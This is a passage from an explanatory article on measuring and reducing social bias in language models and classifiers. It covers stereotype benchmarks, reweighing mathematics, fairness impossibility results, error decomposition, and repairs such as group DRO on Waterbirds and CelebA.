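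Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied far more, by 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the highest and lowest models differed by 14 pairs. If ten people each tossed a coin 72 times, using a coin weighted to land heads 57% of the time (the models' average score), their results would typically span about 18 points. The spread is therefore weak evidence that some seeds produce a model less biased about appearance. The researchers also advise against choosing a seed to reduce bias, since the seed that came closest to 50% on one test was not the closest on the other.

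They then compared 25 models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed in their pretraining data. These are some of the results:

| Change to the corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Remove FLAN, a set of instruction examples, from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by a quality filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
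| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the same filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational value | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Removing Reddit data hardly changed the overall scores. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions. The quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score of one corpus and lowered that of another. Mixing corpora also had unpredictable effects. On StereoSet, a blend of three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma scored 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone.

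The filter for educational value had the largest effect, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, which is more than the spread between seeds. This is the study's best sign that choosing pretraining data can reduce these scores. But the study had only one model per corpus, and the lowest of 25 scores is probably low partly by chance.

### Does the repair have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining and can't rely on post-training. Their evidence includes the flat scores and a test of the models' internal values. They added random noise to a model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", then restored the original values at one point at a time to see how much of the preference returned. In three model families, values copied from the pretrained version worked about as well in the post-trained version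 as its own values did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training therefore seems to leave the underlying associations in place, though it changed the strength of some. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and by 10% in Qwen2.5.

This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves these associations mostly intact, but the researchers' conclusion goes beyond that evidence. They compared existing models and didn't try to remove the associations themselves. Fine-tuning on examples chosen to counter a particular stereotype might work where general-purpose post-training did not. Their comparison of 25 corpora also suggests that intervening in pretraining is difficult, since similar changes had different effects. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

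Later data would also need cleaning. The same associations presumably recur throughout the corpus, so a model trained on a clean first 7% could still learn them from the other 93%.

### Whether sentence tests predict behaviour

The conclusion also depends on two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, whose reliability has been questioned. Paid online workers wrote the sentences for both. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had other workers check a sample from each test, and these workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples but only 62% of StereoSet's. A year later, Blodgett and colleagues found serious noise and reliability problems in CrowS-Pairs too. Its creators accepted the criticism and now warn on the *CrowS-Pairs* code page that the test "may not be a good indicator" of social biases in language models. Yahia's team used a later version that revises some of the English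 pairs. The revision helps with badly written examples, but it doesn't clarify what the score means.

Researchers have also disagreed about the scoring. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) replaced the original CrowS-Pairs method over concerns that it was poorly calibrated. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) investigates how far the make-up of their data explains why CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet disagree despite their very similar purposes and methods. This disagreement matters when judging a repair, because removing Reddit would appear to reduce racial bias on one test and increase it on the other.

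A model's preference between sentences may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) compared how easily gender information can be extracted from a model's internals with how biased the model is at a task. It found no correlation when the two measurements used different datasets (r² = 0.025, so one explained 2.5% of the variation in the other). *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared common "trick tests", built around contrived situations, with tests based on realistic uses. Picking the least biased model on the trick tests was no better than chance at identifying the least biased model on the realistic ones.

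One plausible reason for the mismatch, according to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), is that group signals are usually strong in test sentences but faint in ordinary text. Detection fell from 1.0 on artificial pairs to between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) suggests that a model may also hold an association without acting on it when the legitimate evidence is stronger. For example, a screening model might link truck driving with men but still rank a woman first because she has ten years' experience.

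### What changes after pretraining

Two studies from October 2026 tested models at different stages of post-training, and both found changes in behavior. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. They tested the pretrained model and the checkpoint after each of three later stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. When the prompt didn't give the worker's gender, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the pretrained model's odds after the three stages. For example, if the pretrained model had made half of its artists women, the share after the last stage would be about 76%.

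Post-training raised the share of women the model chose across occupations, to above their share of the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the old stereotypes remained, because the occupations kept much the same order. The model was still most likely to choose women as secretaries and nurses, and least likely to choose them as carpenters and mechanics.

A change of prompt may account for some of the first jump. Gadhia and colleagues gave the pretrained model the opening of a first-person story to continue, but gave the later checkpoints an instruction. The three later figures have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the steady increase from stage to stage is less certain than it looks.

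When the prompt did state the worker's gender, stories about men became considerably more varied in content after post-training. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after fine-tuning, and by the later stages they were not significantly more varied than the pretrained model's.

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) studied whether a fact-checking model's verdict depends on who makes the claim. They attached invented social media profiles to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. They then compared how likely the model was to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, versus a higher-status one, such as accountant.

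Post-training made models more suspicious of lower-status posters in only two of the six families tested, and both had used Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe. The clearest comparison is between two models built from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's own post-training left the gap between jobs almost unchanged, while the Tülu 3 recipe moved it by about 0.8 percentage points against lower-status posters. Since both models had the same pretraining, the difference must come from post-training.

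AlDahoul and Zaki then examined the internal values of OLMo 2 32B, the other affected model. They could read the poster's job from these values almost perfectly at every stage, but the job's effect changed. A lower-status job pushed the pretrained model slightly towards "true" and, after supervised fine-tuning, slightly towards "false". Post-training had not made the model better at detecting jobs, so a test that looked only for information about the job would have missed the reversal.

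The effect is small. Only about 2% of the model's final true-or-false verdicts depended on the poster's job, and in those verdicts post-training mainly removed the earlier leniency towards lower-status posters. None of the seven commercial models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, was more suspicious of lower-status posters.

### Testing checkpoints early

A developer could use the first part of a full run as a trial. Stopping at 7% of pretraining takes about as much compute as the small trial runs in the earlier calculation, which used 6% of the compute of a full run. Because the trial uses the full-size model, it also avoids the risk that a smaller model will respond differently. In OLMo 2 1B, the overall CrowS-Pairs score at that point was within two points of its final value.

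Testing one checkpoint is not enough. OLMo 2 1B's score for stereotypes about social class was 61.1% at step 140,000 and 68.4% at step 150,000, so it makes sense to average several neighbouring checkpoints. Some checkpoints may also be faulty. Yahia and colleagues excluded three early checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model because they performed as if untrained, unlike the ones around them. Someone who tested only one of those might have thought that the training data contained unusually little bias.

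AlDahoul and Zaki found similar problems after pretraining, and describe false findings from earlier stages of their project. Post-training changed how models reacted to details that have nothing to do with truth. An emoji showing the poster's favourite colour shifted a model's answers by up to about 1.2 percentage points more after post-training than before, an increase as large as the one for the poster's job. They call this change in reaction drift, and count a change in bias as real only if it exceeds the drift on irrelevant details.

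Of the 11 model families and sizes tested, five failed at least one basic check but still produced plausible-looking bias figures. Some could hardly tell true claims from false ones, some didn't react as they should when a poster had a record of false posts, and one put almost no probability on the words "true" and "false". The researchers recommend confirming that a model can do the task before measuring its bias, and repeating any surprising result on new examples.

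Another false finding came from adjusting the pretrained model's bias. Post-training made models much better at telling true from false, so the researchers scaled up the pretrained model's bias by the same factor before comparing. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the adjustment turned a change of about 0.4 points into one of nearly 3. The researchers now advise reporting the unadjusted difference between checkpoints first.

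An early test can't catch a bias that arises later, such as the goblins or the suspicion of lower-status posters, so a developer would need to test again after each stage. Knowing the stage still doesn't identify the data responsible. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations in OLMo 2 32B's fine-tuning data for the cause of the suspicion. Claims attributed to someone with a named job were rare, and no single source paired lower-status jobs with skeptical replies. They think the cause is probably spread thinly across the data, and say the decisive test would be to repeat the fine-tuning with and without the suspect examples.

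## The mathematics of reweighting and balancing data

A developer who has traced a bias to a dataset can often leave the records unchanged and adjust only how much each one counts in training. A record with a weight of 2 adds twice as much to the total error as a record with a weight of 1, as if it appeared twice in the dataset. The best-known method for choosing the weights is reweighing, described in Kamiran and Calders (2012), *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Its weights make group and label statistically independent without changing any labels.

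### Deriving the weights

Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 old applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Recruiters marked 180 applicants in group A and 200 in group B as unsuitable. As in the earlier tables, an unsuitable applicant counts as a positive. The share of positives, called the base rate, is 30% in group A, 50% in group B and 38% overall.

If group and label were independent, the share of records with a given group and label would be P(group) × P(label). The actual share is P(group, label). To turn the actual share into the independent one, multiply each record by

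weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

For Bs marked unsuitable, the independent share is 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.152 and the actual share is 0.2, so the weight is 0.76. The other three combinations, or cells, work the same way:

| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsuitable | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| A, suitable | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |
| B, unsuitable | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
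| B, suitable | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 38% (228 of 600 and 152 of 400), while the group sizes and the overall rate are unchanged. Each weight can also be written more simply as the overall rate of a label divided by its rate within the group, such as 0.38 / 0.50 for the unsuitable Bs.

Kamiran and Calders describe two other ways to reach these counts. "Massaging" changes the labels of the applicants whom a preliminary model places closest to the borderline. Here it would relabel 48 suitable As as unsuitable and 48 unsuitable Bs as suitable. Resampling duplicates some records and drops others until each cell has the right size. Weighting and resampling are equivalent in theory, but weighting often gave better results in the image tests that Do, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*. This is probably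 because resampling loses some of the variety in the data.

The company needs each applicant's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods this way to avoid the legal risk of using the group in the decision itself.

### Lost information and empty cells

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative, because the result depends more heavily on fewer records. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

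effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,041, or about 960, so reweighing loses the equivalent of 40 records. The loss grows quickly when a cell is nearly empty. Suppose recruiters had marked 376 As and only 4 Bs as unsuitable. The overall rate is still 38%, but each of those 4 Bs gets a weight of 38, so a clerical error in one of their labels would count 38 times. The effective size of group B falls from 400 to about 27.

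Reweighing fails if recruiters marked no Bs as unsuitable, because the formula divides by zero and there are no records to weight. The reweighing code in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, has no safeguard against this. It would calculate an infinite weight that applies to no records and give the suitable Bs a weight below 1. Group B would then count for less in training, and the share of Bs marked unsuitable would still be zero.

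Do and colleagues cap their weights to keep them from becoming infinite. A cap limits the damage a few odd records can do, but it leaves some of the imbalance in place. It doesn't help with an empty cell, so the company has to find new examples to fill it.

### What the weights leave alone

Reweighing gives each group the same average outcome, but large differences between groups can remain within parts of the data. Suppose half the Bs applied for driving jobs and half for warehouse jobs, and recruiters marked 75% of the B driving applicants as unsuitable but only 25% of the B warehouse applicants. For As, they marked 30% as unsuitable in both jobs. After reweighing, the share marked unsuitable is 38% for As in both jobs, but 65% for Bs who applied for driving jobs and 17% for Bs who applied for warehouse jobs. The weighted average of the two B figures is 38%, so the dataset looks balanced.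 A model that is given the job type and can infer the group may still learn to reject Bs as drivers.

Balancing two attributes separately can also miss a bias against people who combine them. Take 250 applicants in each of four combinations of sex and ethnicity, with these shares marked unsuitable:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Ethnic minority | 40% | 20% | 30% |
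| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In a company's data, men and women can have the same outcome rate, and so can two ethnic groups, even though minority men fare twice as badly as majority men. Reweighing by sex or ethnicity alone then gives every record a weight of exactly 1, which changes nothing. The remedy is to treat each combination of sex and ethnicity as its own group, but every two-valued attribute added doubles the number of groups. The formula in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* requires 64 weights for five such attributes, one for each combination of group and outcome. With 1,000 records, that leaves fewer than 16 per combination on average, so some combinations will probably have almost no records.

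Reweighing by sex does not always remove bias carried by proxy features. In the earlier netball example, the recruiters were prejudiced against women but ignored the hobby itself. Reweighing solves that problem completely, because once sex no longer predicts the label, netball doesn't either. But suppose the recruiters also looked down on netball, and only 30 of their 200 invitations to women went to the 300 who played it. After reweighing, the invitation rate is 16% for netball players and 32% for everyone else, so a model will still learn to rate players lower.

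Reweighing reduces the influence of proxies more than deleting the group column does. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on four datasets, leaving out the sensitive attribute roughly halved the gap between groups in a Dutch census (from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points) but hardly changed it in an American one (16.5 to 16.7). The opposite extreme is to erase every trace of the group from the other features. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a proof that when base rates differ between groups, erasing group information both overall and within each outcome removes everything useful for prediction.

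### Two histories behind the same records

Whether reweighing improves the data depends on why the base rates differ. Suppose the two groups are equally suitable, but recruiters wrongly marked 80 suitable Bs as unsuitable. The true rate is then 30% in both groups. The weights remove the gap created by these mistakes, but they don't restore the correct rate, because the overall rate of 38% includes the 80 mistakes.

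Now suppose that every label is accurate, perhaps because an agency keeps sending Bs who lack the right driving licence. The records are the same, so the weights are too, but this time they teach the model something false about both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share unsuitable in the records | 30% | 50% |
| Share after reweighing | 38% | 38% |
| True share if 80 Bs were mislabelled | 30% | 30% |
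| True share if the labels are accurate | 30% | 50% |

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a formula for how reweighing changes individual scores. In a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates probabilities, it multiplies each person's odds by a fixed factor for their group, which is the weight of the group's positives divided by the weight of its negatives. In the example, this factor is 0.76 / 1.24 = 0.61 for Bs and 1.27 / 0.89 = 1.43 for As. If the labels are accurate, a B with a 60% chance of being unsuitable gets a score of 48%, and an A with a 45% chance gets 54%. With a threshold of 50%, the company flags the A and not the B, even though the B is more likely to be unsuitable. The formula is exact only for large samples and a model that fits the data well and includes the group as an input.

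To see whom reweighting harms, Ionescu and colleagues simulated datasets of 10,000 people with accurate labels and repeated each set-up 3,000 times. In one set-up, a minority of 20% had a condition more often than the majority did (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank, which would normally count as progress, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from the model missing more of the minority's cases.

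When the group with more cases was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points. The overall base rate is always closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's rate has to move further to match it. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with all six types of model tested, so a developer watching only that figure would not have noticed the harm. The simulations are artificial, with features unrelated to group membership, so they show how the harm arises but not how large it would be in a real clinic.

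Ionescu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to postpartum depression. If a minority has a higher rate of depression and doctors record it accurately, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and more mothers go without help. If doctors instead screen the minority less and miss many of its cases, the recorded rate is too low, and reweighting raises the predicted risk toward its true level.

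The company can't calculate from the 1,000 applications which history is true, since both produce the same records. It needs outside evidence, such as a fresh assessment of a sample of Bs by people who don't know the original verdicts. More labels from the recruiters won't help, even for testing. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues that used data from an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Models trained on data with equalised base rates looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points appeared once the researchers corrected the labels in the test data.

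### When a constraint can recover the truth

If the company knows that the labels are prejudiced, it may still be able to train a good model on them. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when this is possible. In their model, the groups are equally good, but the data omits some suitable Bs, mislabels some, or does both. The aim is to recover the classifier that would be most accurate on the true data.

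One of their repairs reweights only group B and takes group A's labels as correct. In the example it would give each of the 200 suitable Bs a weight of 2.33, which brings B's base rate to 30%, the true figure in the first history. Blum and Stangl prove that this works when the only fault is missing suitable Bs or mislabelled ones. With a mixture of faults it can fail completely. Suppose 100 of 400 Bs are suitable, and so are a quarter of the As. Recruiters mislabel half the suitable Bs, and two-thirds of the unsuitable Bs never enter the file. That leaves 50 Bs marked suitable and 150 marked unsuitable, the same proportions as in group A. The weights are therefore all 1, and reweighting does nothing to correct for the 50 mislabelled people.

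Equal opportunity, the fairness constraint that works best in this analysis, can succeed here. It requires the model to pass the same share of suitable applicants in both groups, with suitability judged by the biased labels. Prejudice causes suitable Bs to be mislabeled at random, so those still labeled correctly are typical of suitable Bs in general. The best model therefore passes the same share of these correctly labeled Bs as of suitable As, and satisfies the constraint even on the biased data.

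The constraint also blocks the shortcut of rejecting every B, which can look accurate when most Bs have bad labels. A model that passes no suitable Bs would have to pass no suitable As either, and that would produce a great many errors in group A. This protection works only if group A is large enough and its labels are predictable enough. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, *η* the error rate of the best model, *s* and *u* the shares of suitable and unsuitable Bs who stay in the data, and *ν* the share of suitable Bs who get the wrong label. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best model if

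(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)s(1 − 2ν) − ηu] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)u − ηs(1 − 2ν)] > 0

When the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks better than the right model, and when the second fails, passing everyone looks better. In the delivery company's first history, *r* is 0.4, nobody is missing and *ν* is 80/280, or 0.29. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time, the two expressions are 0.59 and 0.82, so the constraint would work. If instead half the applicants were Bs, the best model was wrong 40% of the time, and recruiters mislabelled 90% of suitable Bs, the first expression would be −0.34 and the trained model would reject everyone.

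| Repair | Suitable Bs missing | Suitable Bs mislabelled | Both kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works, under conditions | Works, under conditions | Works, under conditions |
| Equalised odds | Works, under conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting group B | Works | Works | Fails |

Equalised odds also requires the model to pass the same share of *unsuitable* applicants in both groups. In the mislabelled data, some suitable applicants from group B are labelled unsuitable. The best model passes them, so it appears too lenient towards group B and violates equalised odds.

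These guarantees depend on strong assumptions, including unlimited data and prejudice that affects Bs at random. If recruiters mainly mislabel Bs with foreign degrees, the Bs still labeled suitable are no longer typical of all suitable Bs. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of data, but still requires the most accurate model to be a fair one. Blum and Stangl likewise assume equal base rates. The constraint can therefore make good use of an existing belief about the groups, but anyone applying it has to justify that belief first.

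### Why the measures conflict

Equal base rates also matter for judging a repaired model. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. If TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the model flags, it makes TPR × *pn* correct flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*n* negatives gives the false positive rate:

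FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose the company's model finds 70% of the unsuitable applicants in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct. The base rates are 30% and 50%, as in the records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable applicants | 180 | 200 |
| Correct flags (70% of these) | 126 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 84 | 93 |
| Suitable applicants | 420 | 200 |
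| False positive rate | 20% | 47% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be unsuitable in both groups, but a suitable person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a suitable person in group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

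The theorem shows that PPV, TPR and FPR can't all be equal across two groups if their base rates differ and the model correctly flags some positives and wrongly flags some negatives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. Under the formula, all three can also be equal when the model misses some positives but never flags anyone wrongly, so that FPR is zero in both groups.

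Any two of the three can still be equal. For example, the company could equalise TPR at 70% and FPR at 20% if it accepted that 78% of flags would be correct for Bs and 60% for As. Chouldechova calculated that equalising PPV and FPR in the COMPAS data would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Allowing PPV to differ by even 5 points made a fairly wide range of error rates possible.

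The theorem prevents the three gaps between the groups from all reaching zero, but they can all shrink at once. Suppose an earlier version of the company's model treated As as in the table but was worse at judging Bs, with a TPR of 50%, a PPV of 50% and an FPR of 50%. The gaps were then 20, 10 and 30 points. Improving the model for Bs until it matches the table reduces them to 0, 0 and 27. A trade-off becomes unavoidable when the model can't get any more accurate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* goes further than the theorem when it compares the city's reweighting by nationality to a game of whack-a-mole, in which every gain on one measure worsens another.

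Equalizing the share flagged across groups conflicts with equalizing the error rates for a similar reason. The share of a group that is flagged equals *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate. If groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their flagged shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning unsuitable applicants are no more likely to be flagged than suitable ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that satisfying both conditions amounts to random selection.

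All of this assumes that the base rates are accurate and fixed, and they may be neither. Chouldechova warns that her data leave out offenders whom the police never caught, and may leave out more of them in one group than the other. In the delivery company's first history, the true base rates are equal, so the conflict between the measures exists only in the faulty records, and a developer would be wrong to accept it as inevitable. People may also change their behaviour in response to a model, which changes the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that all three measures can then be equal across groups, though sometimes only if the rewards or penalties attached to a decision differ by group.

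### Will more data help?

A developer who finds that a model makes more errors for one group might reweight the data, collect more examples, record new features or try another type of model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to choose. They split each group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. If two applicants have identical forms and only one turns out to be suitable, no model can get both right. Variance is the error that comes from which applications happen to be in the training sample, because a model trained on a different 1,000 applications would make different predictions. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is the error that remains however many examples the model gets, because that type of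 model is too simple to capture the pattern.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. Suppose the company's model makes errors on 15% of As and 25% of Bs:

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 12% | 2 points | New features |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 3% | 10% | 7 points | More examples |
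| Total | 15% | 25% | 10 points | |

More applications from group B could remove up to 7 of the 10 points. The 2 points due to noise would remain whatever the company did with its existing columns. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to have equal error rates unless it gets new information or makes avoidable errors. Reweighting adds no information, so it could remove those 2 points only by causing avoidable errors, probably for group A.

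The company can't observe the parts directly, but it can estimate them by training on samples of increasing size. Errors typically fall along a curve of the form *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*, where *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and *δ* is a floor made up of noise and bias. If the error for Bs is 25% with 1,000 examples, 20% with 4,000 and 17.5% with 16,000, each fourfold increase halves the first term, and the floor is 15%. Separating noise from bias is harder. One option is to train a more flexible model on the same data. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so if the floor drops, part of it was bias.

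Chen and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. It missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut that gap by 40%. They estimated from their curves that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points, and another of 8 points in false positives. To find the source of the remaining gap, they compared occupations. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, while in other occupations it missed 54% and 46%. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay well. If so, recording more specific job titles would help more than adding people to the dataset.

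Their other two cases also point to different remedies. For book reviews, where the model predicted ratings less accurately when the author was a woman, the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. For intensive-care patients, more data narrowed only some of the differences between ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, the error rate in predicting deaths ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnicity, which makes them a group to collect more records for, or more detailed ones. These conclusions are extrapolated from fitted curves, and the researchers note that the floor is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

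The method also assumes that the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. If the delivery company's recruiters marked down every B applicant with a foreign degree, a model could learn that rule perfectly, and its measured error would fall towards zero in both groups as the data grew.

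## Experiments on repairing classifiers

The methods above require a table that records each person's group. Photographs don't usually come with labels for their backgrounds, so a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on backgrounds can't reweight the images until someone labels the background in each one. Researchers study repairs for this kind of bias on image collections with a known shortcut, where they can count how often the shortcut causes the classifier to make an error before and after the repair.

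### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the most common test bed. Its images are pictures of birds placed on photographs of land or water, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches in only half of the test images, so a classifier that relies on the background will make many mistakes.

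CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the usual task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is a naturally occurring shortcut in this dataset, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on each collection. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. It had classified almost every training image correctly, including the exceptions, apparently by memorising those exceptions without learning to ignore the shortcut.

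Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer a mathematical account of why the shortcut wins. Let *β*ₛ be the strength of the background as a visual feature, *β*꜀ the strength of the bird, and *α* the share of training images in which the two match. At the start of training, the network's score for an image moves towards the right answer at a speed proportional to

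matching images: *β*꜀ + *β*ₛ(2*α* − 1)

exceptions: *β*꜀ − *β*ₛ(2*α* − 1)

If the second expression is negative, training at first makes the network worse at the exceptions. In Waterbirds *α* is 0.95, so this happens whenever the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If *α* were 0.5, the background term would vanish, which is the argument for balancing the data. The formula describes an idealised network with separate parts for bird and background, but Fazla and Hashemi also found that a real ResNet-50 learned from backgrounds much faster than from birds.

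### Subsampling to equal groups

The simplest repair is to discard images until all the groups are the same size. In Waterbirds that would leave 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 in total. Fazla and Hashemi tested a less drastic version, which keeps all 240 exceptions and adds randomly chosen matching images until the subset reaches a set size:

| Share of data kept | Matching images (approx.) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
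|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| 20% | 720 | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| 40% | 1,680 | 86.6% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 2,640 | 83.5% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 3,600 | 81.5% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 4,555 | 81.2% | 98.0% |

Each batch of extra matching images lowered the classifier's accuracy on its worst group. The smallest subset helps because it is balanced, since a random 10% of the data gave only 62.2%. So few images are enough partly because the network was already pretrained to recognize objects. A network trained from scratch would probably lose much more accuracy from such a cut.

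This requires labeling the background of every training image. It also doesn't necessarily save computing, because Fazla and Hashemi trained for as many steps on the small subsets as on the full data. A subset can also reverse the shortcut. MetaShift, a collection of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, has 300 exceptions among 1,800 training images, so a 10% subset chosen by the same rule contains only exceptions. Training on that subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 73.2% for all the data and 80.8% for a 20% subset.

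A developer without group labels can still subsample the larger classes, such as landbirds. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) mentions that this repair is sometimes effective. Developers can also enlarge the small groups with generated images, as discussed below.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps all the data but changes what training tries to minimise. Let *ℓᵢ* be the loss on example *i*, a number that is larger the worse the model's answer is. With *n* examples in total and *n*_g in group *g*, the two objectives are

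ordinary training: minimise (1/*n*) Σ *ℓᵢ* over all examples

group DRO: minimise the largest value, over all groups *g*, of (1/*n*_g) Σ *ℓᵢ* over the examples in *g*

In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. Under group DRO, their average loss is the whole objective whenever it is the highest of any group. In practice, the program keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss, whereas reweighing fixes its weights before training.

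Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective can fail completely with large networks. A network that classifies every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Group DRO needs something that prevents a perfect fit, such as stopping the training early or penalising large weights. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
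|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% |

Early stopping is a common way to keep a network from memorising its data. With ordinary training, it made the bias much worse, presumably because training stopped after the network had learned the shortcut but before it had learned the exceptions.

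Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In one Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant the developer chooses and *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group. The added term is 1.8 times as large for the group of 56 as for the group of 184.

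### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a helper model's mistakes in place of these labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a helper model in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each listed example appears *λ* times and every other example once.
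4. Train the final model on this set.

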